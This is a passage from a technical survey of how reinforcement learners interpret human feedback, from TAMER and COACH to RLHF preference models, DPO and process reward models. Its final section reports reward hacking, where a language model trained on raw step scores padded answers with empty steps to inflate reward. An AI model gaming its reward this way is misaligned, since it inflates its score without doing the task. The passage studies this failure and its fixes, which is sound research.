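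A restart did help another algorithm that updates mainly nearby states. In mountain car, again with the 19 stored models, the car reached the top sooner with a restart than without one at every discount factor of 0.3 or higher. Even so, the car did best at γ = 0.7 and did badly above 0.9.

Making all feedback negative could also break positive reward cycles, because the learner would hurry to end the episode. This works only if every possible ending is good. In their last experiment, Knox and Stone added a pit that was closer to the start than the goal was. A robot that acted only to end the punishment would have gone straight into the pit. VI-TAMER with a restart again did best. Without a restart, aVI-TAMER succeeded more often than VI-TAMER, probably because it was worse at finding the loops that earned praise.

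### Feedback as an advantage

TAMER and VI-TAMER rely on the assumption that an action deserves the same score however good the learner has become. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided green ones. The researchers told each participant that the dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and in the first two rounds it behaved accordingly. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest safe route.

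In the third round, every dog took the detour. The table shows the feedback for its first step, on a scale from −50 to 50. The last column gives the sign we would expect if people reported the step's advantage over the dog's earlier behaviour.

| Earlier behaviour | Average feedback | Median feedback | Expected sign of the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | Positive |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | Zero |
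| Good | −10.8 | −18 | Negative |

People tended to praise the step when it was an improvement and criticise it otherwise, so their feedback clearly depended on what the dog had done before. The feedback fits the advantage less well, because an alright dog that was only doing what it always did has an advantage of zero, yet it received as much criticism as a good dog that had got worse. Participants had seen examples of all three kinds of behaviour, so some may have compared the alright dog with the good one.

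MacGlashan and colleagues used the advantage as their model of feedback in an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). An actor-critic method has two parts. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates values and sends the actor a TD error, whose average is the advantage. COACH puts the trainer in the critic's place. After action a in state s receives feedback f, it changes the policy's parameters θ by:

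Δθ = α × f × ∇π(a | s)/π(a | s)

The fraction divides the direction that makes the action more likely by the action's current probability. Suppose the learner at B goes right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−h)), where h is a parameter that starts at 0, and the step size α is 1. If it steps right and receives +1, h rises to 0.5 and the probability of going right rises from 50% to 62%. If it steps left and receives −0.5, h rises to 0.25 and the probability of going right rises to 56%. If the trainer does nothing, the policy stays the same.

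The trainer's praise for a correct move can fade as the learner improves, just as the move's advantage can. A trainer can also praise a mediocre action while the learner is performing badly and criticise the same action later.

The real-time version applies feedback to what the learner did a fraction of a second earlier. It also keeps a trace, a running record of recent actions, so that one piece of feedback can affect many of them. The trainer can choose a short or a long trace.

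MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds from camera images. One of the researchers taught the robot five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. TAMER learned only three of them. It failed at the two that the trainer built up from simpler behaviours. For one of these, the trainer taught the robot to follow a ball, then used the ball to lure it to a cylinder. The trainer knew how COACH worked and used strategies that suited it, so the test is more a demonstration of COACH than a fair comparison with TAMER.

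They also found a case where praise made TAMER worse. They used many rewards in quick succession to train the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, and then trained it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. After they rewarded it once for staying, it moved forward.

Suppose the rapid rewards had raised TAMER's predicted score for staying to 5, and the score for moving forward was 3. The single reward of 1 is lower than 5, so TAMER lowers its prediction for staying. If that prediction falls below 3, moving forward has the higher score. In COACH, by contrast, any positive feedback makes the action more likely.

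### Feedback as evidence

A third group of methods uses each comment to update a belief about which actions are correct, as the action-signalling learner of Ho and colleagues does. One is Policy Shaping, which Griffith and colleagues introduced in 2013. As *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* describes it, the method counts how often the trainer has called an action right in a given state and subtracts how often the trainer has called it wrong. If the difference is Δ and the trainer's comments are correct with probability C, then:

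P(action is good) = C^Δ/(C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, each "right" multiplies the odds that the action is good by 4, and each "wrong" divides them by 4. Two more "right" than "wrong" comments make the probability 94%. With C = 0.5, the trainer is guessing, so the comments don't change the odds.

The learner can combine this with what it has learned from ordinary rewards by multiplying the two sets of probabilities and rescaling them. Suppose ordinary rewards have taught it to go right at B with probability 0.3 and left with probability 0.7, and the trainer has twice called right correct and once called left wrong. The products are 0.3 × 0.94 for right and 0.7 × 0.2 for left. After rescaling, the learner goes right about 67% of the time.

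The survey lists this method among those that treat feedback as reward. But the method does not add up feedback across steps, so the learner gains nothing by returning to B to be told "right" again.

SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), from Loftin and colleagues, also models how often a trainer comments, so it can treat silence as evidence about whether an action was correct. Suppose a trainer praises 80% of correct actions, criticises 10% of mistakes and otherwise does nothing. Silence then follows 20% of correct actions and 90% of mistakes, so it divides the odds that the action was correct by 4.5. If the trainer instead praises 10% of correct actions and criticises 80% of mistakes, silence multiplies those odds by 4.5.

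Loftin and colleagues found trainers of both kinds. The instructions trainers receive also matter. In experiments by Cederborg and colleagues, some trainers were told that the learner would treat silence as positive, and others that it would treat silence as negative. To do well, the learner had to interpret silence the way its trainer had been told it would.

According to MacGlashan and colleagues, Policy Shaping and SABL assume that feedback does not depend on how good the learner currently is. If a trainer praises the detour at first and criticises it later, the two comments cancel out and Policy Shaping learns nothing about the detour.

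### Which methods work with which feedback

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) compared four algorithms under three kinds of feedback in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*. The algorithms were TAMER, COACH, E-COACH (their own variant of COACH) and Q-learning, a standard method that estimates action values from rewards. Reward feedback is the task's immediate reward, policy feedback is 1 for a correct action and 0 for any other, and advantage feedback is the action's advantage over the learner's current policy. They supported their analysis with ten runs of TAMER, E-COACH and Q-learning in a ten-by-ten grid.

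| Algorithm | Reward feedback | Policy feedback | Advantage feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | Fails, because it ignores later rewards | Learns the correct actions if it explores enough | No proof, and mixed results in tests |
| COACH | Can settle on the wrong behaviour, because it ignores the discount factor | Same problem | Should converge |
| E-COACH | Proof of convergence | Proof of convergence | Proof of convergence |
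| Q-learning | Earlier proofs of convergence | Learns the correct actions | No proof, but good results in the grid |

In Shah and colleagues' example where COACH goes wrong, going left earns a total reward of about 14 and going right earns 10, but much of the reward on the left comes late. When the discount factor γ is below 0.6, the learner should go right, but COACH acts as if γ were 1 and goes left. E-COACH corrects this by multiplying each update by γ once for every step since the episode began. Shah and colleagues state in their summary that COACH can go wrong under all three kinds of feedback, but in their detailed analysis they expect it to converge under advantage feedback.

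E-COACH can handle both rewards and advantages because its trace credits each comment to every earlier action in the episode. If the comments are rewards, the credits for an action add up to the return that followed it. If they are advantages, later comments average out to zero, leaving only the action's own advantage. When E-COACH converges, it settles on a policy that small changes don't improve, which may not be the best policy.

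The result for policy feedback needs an extra condition, because the proof assumes that a learner which always acts correctly collects 1 + γ + γ² + … forever. If the episode ends at a goal, these rewards stop. In the corridor, if a trainer gives 1 for moving right and 0 for moving left, the return from C is 1 for entering G and γ/(1 − γ²) for moving left and right repeatedly. The second return is larger when γ is above about 0.62. Both E-COACH and Q-learning then get a higher return by avoiding the goal, unless reaching it sends them back to A.

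### Choosing a method

A designer can find out what a trainer's feedback means by repeating the virtual-dog test on a small scale. The trainer comments on the same action from two learners, one that usually does worse than that action and one that usually does better. If the comments agree, the trainer is judging actions by a fixed standard, and TAMER or a Bayesian method is suitable. The Bayesian method is better when the trainer makes mistakes or often stays silent. If the trainer praises the action from the worse learner but criticizes it from the better one, the trainer is judging improvement, and COACH is suitable. Long traces are risky unless later comments average out to zero.

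Ordinary reinforcement learning with a high discount factor is appropriate when the person scores only the immediate result of each step, as when a diner rates each dish. Shah and colleagues note that people rarely teach this way. For tasks with a goal, Knox and Stone recommend that a learner either act myopically or start again after reaching the goal. They advise the myopic option for practical applications until someone finds a far-sighted method that works in large worlds.

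Later work applied these methods to harder tasks without changing their interpretation of feedback. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced TAMER's simple model with a neural network so that it could learn the Atari game Bowling from screen images. Nine people each trained a copy for 15 minutes. All nine copies played at least as well as their trainers, and six played better, which suggests that people can recognise good play they cannot produce. The original TAMER learned nothing useful in the same time. In 2019, Arumugam and colleagues reported success with a similar version of COACH in the video game Minecraft.

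Other researchers have tried to read feedback from facial expressions, gestures and brain signals. Trainers then don't have to press buttons, but the meaning of the signal is just as uncertain. The 2021 survey suggested building learners that work out which kind of feedback a trainer is giving and adapt to it during training. Another approach is to have people compare two stretches of behaviour instead of scoring each action.

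## Learning a reward from comparisons of behaviour

A person compares two clips of behaviour and says which is better, without having to score either. The learning program works out the scores by looking for a reward function that would explain the person's choices. Christiano and colleagues made this method popular in 2017, and developers have since used it to train language models such as ChatGPT. It is a common form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

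Researchers call each clip a segment, meaning a short run of states and actions. Most methods give every segment a score, S, and assume that the person usually picks the segment with the higher score, but not always:

P(person prefers segment 1) = 1/(1 + e^(S₂ − S₁))

The probability is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if segment 1 is one point ahead, and 95% if it is three points ahead.

The program computes the scores from its current guess at the reward function. It then adjusts the guess to make the person's actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss over all comparisons:

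loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(1 preferred) + μ₂ log P(2 preferred)]

Here μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0 if the person chose segment 1, and the reverse if they chose segment 2. Both are 0.5 if they had no preference. If the current guess gives segment 1 a score of 2 and segment 2 a score of 1, the loss is 0.31 when the person chose segment 1 and 1.31 when they chose segment 2, so a surprising choice changes the guess more.

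To use these formulas, a designer has to decide what the score measures. If people are comparing something else, the program can learn numbers that fit their choices but are not rewards.

### Three accounts of what people compare

Most methods assume that people compare partial returns, so a segment's score is the sum of its rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people compare regret instead. The score is then the sum of the optimal advantages of the segment's actions, which is 0 if every action is optimal and negative otherwise. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes a third score, the partial return plus the value the person expects from the segment's final state onward.

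All three accounts disagree about two mistakes in the three-state corridor. In one segment, the learner moves left from C to B. In the other, it moves left from A and stays at A.

| What the person compares | Score of left at C | Score of left at A | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 0 | No preference |
| Regret, with the sign reversed | −1.9 | −0.81 | Left at A, with probability 75% |
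| Partial return plus final value | 8.1 | 7.29 | Left at C, with probability 69% |

Someone who compares regret dislikes the move from C because it wastes more. Someone who looks at the final state prefers it, because the learner ends up closer to the goal. (The last row discounts the final value by one step, so each score is the move's action value.)

If both segments start in the same state, actions have no random effects and the person values states correctly, the last two accounts always predict the same choice. Regret is then the value of the starting state minus the third score. Since the starting value is the same for both segments, the one with the higher third score has the lower regret.

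Knox and colleagues illustrate the weakness of partial return with two clips of a car. In one, the car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, it avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher partial return because only the second includes a penalty, for the scrape, but most people would surely prefer the second.

The partial-return and regret accounts also differ when outcomes depend on chance. Buying a lottery ticket is usually a bad decision, even for someone who wins. A winning ticket scores well on partial return because of the prize, but poorly on regret because buying it was a mistake.

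### Which account fits people's choices

To test the first two accounts, Knox and colleagues taught people on Amazon Mechanical Turk about a delivery van in a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move cost 1 or 2, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The participants then compared pairs of short drives. After removing people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

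The regret model predicted these choices better than the partial return model, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62. A coin toss would have a loss of 0.69. The regret model assigned a probability of about 57% to the choices people made, and the partial return model assigned about 54%, so neither predicted individual choices well.

The start and end of a segment mattered to people. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the drive that improved the van's position more (a rank correlation of at least 0.3).

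The regret model also needed fewer choices to learn a good reward function. With about 90 choices or fewer, it led to near-optimal driving more often than partial return did. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. These results include a second batch of choices that the researchers had collected purely to help partial return. Without that batch, partial return did worse than random driving.

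However, the van's moves had no random effects, so comparing the quality of decisions gives the same result as comparing how much each segment raised or lowered the expected return. The experiment shows that people look beyond the rewards in a segment, but it does not show that they judge decisions rather than outcomes.

Knox and colleagues also proved that if people followed each account exactly, unlimited comparisons by regret would always be enough for a program to find the best behaviour, while unlimited comparisons by partial return sometimes would not. Suppose a risky action wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability, and a safe action earns 0. The risky action is better on average. Someone who always picks the higher partial return ranks the win first, the safe action second and the loss last. They would give the same ranking if the prize were 9, even though the safe action would then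 be better on average.

Someone who compares regret prefers both risky outcomes to the safe one when the prize is 11, and prefers the safe one to both when the prize is 9, so the program can tell the two cases apart. It can also do this when people compare partial return, if their choices vary as the logistic formula assumes, because it can infer the size of the prize from how often they pick each segment.

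### When the learned reward is really an advantage

In their 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues examined what a program learns if people compare regret but the program assumes they compare partial returns. Under both accounts, the score is a sum of one number per step, and the program finds the numbers that best explain the choices. If the choices come from regret, those numbers estimate the optimal advantage, even though the designer calls them rewards.

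An early sign of this appeared in the work of Christiano and colleagues, whose learned reward functions, according to Marklund and Van Roy, reflected future rewards.

If the program learns the advantages exactly, treating them as rewards does no harm. As when V* is the potential in potential-based shaping, the best action in each state has a reward of 0 and every other action has a negative reward, so the learner behaves optimally with any discount factor.

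The mistake can even speed up learning. In 100 small grid worlds, Knox and colleagues trained a standard Q-learning program on advantages estimated from 100,000 simulated comparisons, and it learned faster than with the true reward. It learned faster still with the exact advantages. Skipping this training and picking the action with the highest advantage in each state would have been quicker.

In practice, a program has only estimates, so the highest number in a state may be slightly above or below 0. This doesn't affect a learner that always picks the highest number, but it can mislead one that adds the numbers up.

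### Adding a constant to every step

The simplest error of this kind is a constant c added to every advantage. If two segments each have n steps, both scores rise by nc and the difference between them stays the same. Therefore, no number of comparisons between segments of equal length can reveal the error.

In the corridor, every move right now has a reward of c, and moves left from A, B and C have rewards of c − 0.81, c − 1.71 and c − 1.9. A learner at C with γ = 0.9 can enter G, which earns c and ends the episode. It can also shuttle between C and B forever, for a return of:

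(c − 1.9 + 0.9c)/(1 − 0.81) = 10c − 10

This is more than c when c is above 10/9, or about 1.11. The threshold is the same for a learner that starts at A or B.

| Constant c | Return for entering G from C | Return for shuttling between C and B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 |

A learner that picks the highest number in each state goes right whatever c is, while one that adds up the numbers never finishes once c is above 10/9, even though the person's comparisons fit both versions equally well. Without discounting, this threshold falls to 0.81, because each bump into the wall at A then brings a gain.

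Adding a negative constant to every reward can do harm where finishing is bad. If entering G gave a reward of −5 and all other rewards were 0, the learner should stay out. But with γ = 0.9 and a constant below −5/9, it would enter G to stop losing reward at every step.

Knox and colleagues tested how often such errors matter. They simulated comparisons based on regret in 90 small grid worlds, with 10, 100 or 1,000 comparisons, segments of one or two steps, and choices with or without random variation, for a total of 1,080 runs. In each run, one learner picked the action with the highest learned number, and another treated the numbers as rewards and maximised their sum.

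They used the loop with the highest total of learned numbers to predict which learner would do better. If that total is positive, the loop is a positive reward cycle, and a learner that adds up the numbers without discounting never finishes. If the total is negative, going round forever would make the learner's sum fall without limit, so it finishes. Each tendency is harmful in tasks where the best behaviour is the opposite.

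The two learners performed equally well in 1,005 of the runs and differed in 75. Of those differences, 73 went in the predicted direction, and in the other two cases both learners were near-optimal. The sign of the best loop therefore usually predicts which learner is at risk. However, Knox and colleagues did not work out what determines the sign, so a designer cannot predict it before training.

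### Including steps after the end

One way to remove the error is to subtract each state's highest learned number from all the numbers for that state. The best action then has a reward of 0. This made the two learners behave identically in the 90 grid worlds.

But Knox and colleagues advise against the subtraction, because the designer may be wrong about how people compare. If people do compare partial returns, the learned numbers are true rewards and the subtraction can ruin them. In the corridor, it would turn the prize of 10 into 0 and the reward for left at C into −10, with 0 everywhere else, so the learner would have no reason to go right from A or B.

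They recommend that some of the segments people compare include steps after termination. The program treats the learner as staying in the terminal state during these steps, with the reward for each step fixed at 0.

For example, one two-step segment enters G from C and then rests there, and another moves right from A to B to C. Neither contains a mistake, so a person who compares regret should choose each half the time. With a constant of 1.2, the first segment scores 1.2 and the second 2.4, so the program predicts that the person will choose the second 77% of the time. The person's even split between the segments is now evidence against the constant.

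In 30 grid worlds, this moved the highest number in each state closer to 0, especially with many comparisons. It made a large difference to learners that added up the numbers. But the highest numbers did not reach exactly 0, and Knox and colleagues warn that an arbitrary tendency to seek or avoid the end of an episode often remains.

Some projects avoid the problem by giving every episode the same length, so that adding a constant to the reward changes the total for every behaviour by the same amount. This doesn't help in tasks where the learner should finish as soon as it can.

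### Choices based on mistaken beliefs

A person who compares segments by regret also needs correct beliefs about what each action leads to. Marklund and Van Roy give the example of a robot looking for treasure in a grid. Moving left leads to a dead end, but the person believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, near the treasure, so they prefer the segment that moves left. A program that has the real layout and assumes the person is comparing regret can wrongly conclude that there is a large reward on the left, although the person doesn't want anything there.

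Marklund and Van Roy's method fits two functions at once, a reward r for each step and a value V for the final state. It can attribute the person's mistake to V and still learn the correct r. Similarly, someone may prefer chess positions in which the opponent has lost a queen only because they expect this to lead to a win. The method can account for the queen's importance in V and reserve r for winning.

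They tested it with two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. One believed the robot could pass through the outer walls and come out on the opposite side. The program recovered the same reward function from both, but needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster when both segments in a pair ended in the same state, because the final values then cancelled out.

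The table shows whether a program with unlimited data learns a reward that matches the person's goals, according to Marklund and Van Roy's analysis. For the case where people compare regret, the analysis assumes that the program knows how the world works.

| How the person chooses | Program assumes partial return | Program assumes regret | Program assumes partial return plus final value |
|---|---|---|---|
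| Partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with mistaken beliefs | No | No | No |
| Partial return plus final value | Not always | Not always | Yes |

The "yes" for a program that assumes people compare partial return, when they actually compare regret, depends on the advantages being exact. Marklund and Van Roy also consider only behaviour that never ends, so adding a constant to every step's reward cannot change which behaviour is best.

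The third method is the safest choice in this table, but it requires learning an extra function. Marklund and Van Roy found that learning slowed considerably as the final values became larger. They used only simulated choosers, so their results don't show whether people compare segments this way.

### Changing how people compare

A designer can try to get people to compare what the program assumes they compare, instead of changing the program to suit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with the delivery task in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They first displayed each segment's partial return or regret next to it. A designer couldn't do this in practice without already knowing the reward, but it shows how far people can be influenced. They then tried teaching people to calculate one of the two scores, and finally changed only the question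 they asked people.

| Change | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|
| Display the score | Clear | Clear |
| Teach people to calculate it | Clear | Clear |
| Teach them in one task and test them in another | Clear | None |
| Change the question | Small | Not statistically significant |

The control group for the last test answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups were asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making". The first test had about 40 people per group, but the other tests had only nine or ten per group, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

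The test in a new task also supports the regret model, because the control group followed regret more closely than people trained on partial return followed partial return. People who had learned to calculate regret followed it no more closely than the control group did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret in an unfamiliar task was tiring, and suggest teaching people to judge it by intuition.

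The results were less clear in a version of the delivery task with tunnels that moved the van to a random place. Asking about decision-making did not significantly shift people towards regret. Another question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people consider the outcome as well as the rewards along the way, but it significantly shifted their choices towards regret. Designers who change the wording should therefore check its effect on a task where they know the true reward.

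Getting people to follow an account of preference does not always produce a better reward function. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people to compare partial returns and tested them in the same task. People made the comparisons as taught, but the program learned worse behaviour from their choices than from the control group's. The researchers attribute this to information that comparisons of partial return leave out. They suggest collecting both kinds of comparison, since comparing partial returns can show that winning a lottery is better than losing, while the other kind can show that buying a ticket is a mistake.

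### Language models trained on comparisons

When developers train a language model on comparisons, a person usually reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. Each reply counts as one action, so each segment has one step and its partial return is the reward for that reply. The developers then train the model to produce replies with high learned rewards, without adding the rewards of later replies. In a conversation with several turns, this is the same as setting γ to 0.

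Knox and colleagues argue that choosing the reply with the highest score is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because a reply can affect the rest of the conversation. For example, a clarifying question may not be helpful in itself but may lead to a much better answer later. If the score is an advantage, it already includes such effects, so choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct. The program is the same under both interpretations, but only the second explains why it should work.

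This interpretation assumes that people compare regret when they judge replies, but the experiments supporting the regret model used vehicles in small grids. If the conversation ends with the reply, regret and partial return predict the same choice between two replies to a prompt, so these comparisons cannot show which account is right.

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, and developers often treat this as a separate reinforcement learning problem in which only the last token earns the learned score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids the separate reward function. It fits the language model's own probabilities to people's choices, using this score for reply y to prompt x:

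S(y) = β log [π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a fixed reference model, usually a copy of the model from before this training, and β is a positive constant. The probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the score is a sum with one term per token. With β = 0.1, a token whose probability has risen from 20% to 40% adds about 0.07 to the score.

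Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, showed what these numbers mean if each token counts as an action. For the optimal policy π*, they satisfy:

β log [π*(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

The right-hand side is the token's reward plus the change in value, which in this setting is the token's optimal advantage. When these terms are summed over a whole reply, the values cancel, as in potential-based shaping, except for the value of the prompt, which is the same for both replies. The two scores therefore differ by the difference in total reward.

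DPO can therefore fit any token-level reward while learning only advantages. Rafailov and colleagues also show that the model's raw outputs, before conversion to probabilities, act as a Q-function. These values include a penalty for departing from the reference model, so a token's advantage can be positive, unlike the optimal advantages in the corridor.

A constant added to every step is not a problem for DPO. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to 1, so training cannot raise every token's score by the same amount. The model also generates text directly from its probabilities, without a second stage that adds up the scores as rewards.

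There is little evidence that DPO gives credit to the right tokens. In their main example, Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry level to management. The trained model's scores changed mainly at the altered words. Rafailov and colleagues describe this result as qualitative and call for larger studies.

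Rafailov and colleagues also tested whether searching for summaries with a higher total probability gives better ones, as their theory suggests. Keeping five candidates during the search raised the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to a reference summary by 10 to 15%. With more candidates, the summaries became much longer and worse, which they take as a sign that the search was exploiting errors in the learned reward.

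*Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) supports the link to regret by showing that the comparison formula for tokens is equivalent to the regret model. But *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) argues that comparing whole replies does not model preferences between unfinished ones. People may agree that a reply is worse without judging where it went wrong, so the model has to infer this from other replies. Developers can get more direct evidence by scoring the individual steps of a model's reasoning.

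## Scoring the steps of a language model's reasoning

A language model may write thousands of words of working before it answers a maths problem, but the program that trains it often checks only the final answer. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the reward is 0 for every token until the end and the discount factor γ is 1. Every token in the response therefore has the same return, 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

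Suppose a model writes ten steps and makes an arithmetic slip in the eighth, so its answer is wrong. All ten steps have a return of 0, so training also makes the seven good steps before the slip less likely. If a second slip cancels the first, the answer is right and training reinforces both slips. These errors in credit average out over many attempts, because good steps appear more often in right answers. But a model that never solves a problem learns nothing from it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) calls this sparse reward the root cause of why credit is hard to assign.

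A process reward model (PRM) is a separate model that scores each step of a language model's reasoning, where a step is often a line or a paragraph. An outcome reward model instead gives one score to the whole answer. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues recruited people to label individual steps. Their dataset, PRM800K, is still a standard source of human labels.

### Correctness, value and advantage

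A high score can mean that a step is correct, that the model is likely to reach the right answer after it, or that the step made the right answer more likely. Since the only reward is 1 for a right answer, the chance of reaching one is a value. The change in that chance is an advantage, because a step only adds text and earns no reward itself.

The table gives four possible next steps for a model whose chance of success is currently 0.8. The numbers are made up.

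| Next step | Correct? | Value after the step | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the key simplification | Yes | 0.95 | +0.15 |
| Restates the question | Yes | 0.8 | 0 |
| Makes a slip that the model usually notices | No | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Makes a true remark that leads towards a dead end | Yes | 0.5 | −0.3 |

The slip is the only incorrect step, but the true remark does more damage. Restating the question scores as fully correct and has a high value, but it makes no progress.

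Values and advantages also depend on which model finishes the solution. A strong model may recover from an error that would lead a weaker model to a wrong answer, even though the error is incorrect in both cases.

### Labels from people and from sampled completions

People who label reasoning steps usually judge whether each step is correct. Because human labeling is expensive, many developers instead have a language model finish the solution several times from a given step and count how often it gets the right answer. The fraction of correct answers is a Monte Carlo estimate of that step's value.

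Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared the two kinds of label. They sampled eight completions from each step and counted the step as correct if at least one completion reached the right answer. If the model that writes the completions has a 10% chance of recovering from a wrong step, at least one of the eight succeeds 57% of the time, so the wrong step usually gets the label "correct". If the model also has a 10% chance of success from a correct step in a hard problem, that step gets the label "incorrect" 43% of the time.

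The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter process reward models (PRMs) on each kind of label, and on labels from a larger language model that judged each step directly. In one test, each PRM had to find the first mistake in a solution or indicate that there was none. The score for this test, F1, is high only if the PRM does well on solutions both with and without mistakes. In the other test, the PRM picked one of eight finished answers to each problem, and the researchers checked whether that answer was right.

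| Source of labels | Training examples | Finding the first mistake (F1) | Picking one of eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Sampled completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The order reverses between the two tests. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to language models often reaching right answers through faulty steps, especially on hard problems. A PRM that predicts success should give such an answer a high score, while one that checks the steps should give it a low one. But the differences in the last column are small, and none of these PRMs did better than taking the most common of the eight answers, which was right 66.2% of the time.

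The human labels also covered different solutions from the other two sets, so the fairest comparison is between the judge's labels and those from completions, which covered the same solutions. Zhang and colleagues kept only the examples on which these two sets agreed about where the error was, which left about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on this smaller set found mistakes about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Their released 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on more data filtered the same way, had an F1 of 73.5 and picked a right answer 67.6% of the time.

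The meaning of the labels also determines how to combine the scores into one. For example, a solution's three steps might score 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. If these are independent probabilities that each step is correct, the probability that all three are correct is their product, 0.48. If they are chances of eventual success, the last score already reflects the earlier steps, so the solution's score should be 1.0. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for PRMs trained on sampled completions, and that the product or the minimum worked better for the other PRMs.

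A developer therefore can't tell from the name "process reward model" (PRM) whether a model's scores are rewards or values. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) trains its PRM to predict the share of completions that succeed, so its scores are values. Other methods use completions only to locate an error. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes one called OmegaPRM, which tests a step in the middle of a wrong solution and then searches the earlier or later half in the same way. With 16 steps, this takes about four tests instead of 16, but it can pick the wrong step if the completing model recovers from the error.

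### How filler steps earn reward

Using values as rewards causes the same problem as giving a learner V* as the reward for every state it reaches. Suppose a model has a 0.4 chance of solving a problem at the start, and its three steps raise this to 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. If the model receives the value after each step as a reward, its return is 0.6 + 0.8 + 1.0 = 2.4. Now suppose it writes "Let us continue carefully" twice after the second step. Its chance of success stays at 0.8, so the two filler steps add 0.8 each and raise the return to 4.0 without improving the answer.

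If the reward is the change in the score, the original solution earns 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6. The padded one also earns 0.2 + 0.2 + 0 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.6. The intermediate scores cancel, as in the shaping theorem, and only the rise from 0.4 to 1.0 remains. Scoring steps for correctness doesn't by itself prevent padding from being rewarded, because a harmless remark is correct and would earn a full point every time.

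Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, saw this happen in training. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, with PPO and tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems. A right answer earned a reward of 5, and in some runs a PRM added a score between 0 and 1 for each step. They had trained the PRM on labels from eight sampled completions per step.

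With the raw step scores, the model learned to write more and more steps and to make them shorter. In one example, it began with general statements such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and then wrote steps of a single word or an emoji. The PRM rated these as poor and gave some of them only 0.12 to 0.20. But even at 0.12 each, 42 empty steps earn as much as a right answer, and the total in this example reached 146.42.

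| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.90% |
| Right answers only | 30.58% |
| Right answers plus an outcome reward model | 30.57% |
| Right answers plus raw step scores | 11.16% after one epoch |
| Right answers plus clipped scores | 30.30% |
| Right answers plus delta scores | 30.68% |
| Right answers plus clipped and delta scores | 31.44% |

Rescaling the step scores to a standard range only delayed the collapse. Accuracy was 29.66% after two epochs (passes through the training problems) and 12.36% after five. In tests on artificially padded solutions, subtracting a fixed penalty for each step could still favour some kinds of repetition, and so could dividing by the number of steps.

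Clipping subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with 0, so no step can earn a positive reward. With a threshold of 0.9, the three steps in the example earn −0.3, −0.1 and 0. Each filler step earns another −0.1, so padding now lowers the total reward.

The delta rule subtracts the next step's score from each step's own score, which is the reverse of rewarding progress. The last step gets no step reward, and the second-to-last keeps its full score. In the example, the rewards are 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, then 0.8, then 0. But the training update for a step uses all the rewards from that step onward, and the step rewards add up to the step's own score, which is 0.6 for the first step and 0.8 for the second. Later steps' scores therefore don't affect a step's update, but the reward for the final answer does.

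The rule leaves a small loophole. After the second step, a filler step is worth 0.8 plus the reward for the answer, while finishing immediately is worth only the reward for the answer. If the designer clips the scores first, no step can be worth more than finishing, which may be one reason the combination did best.

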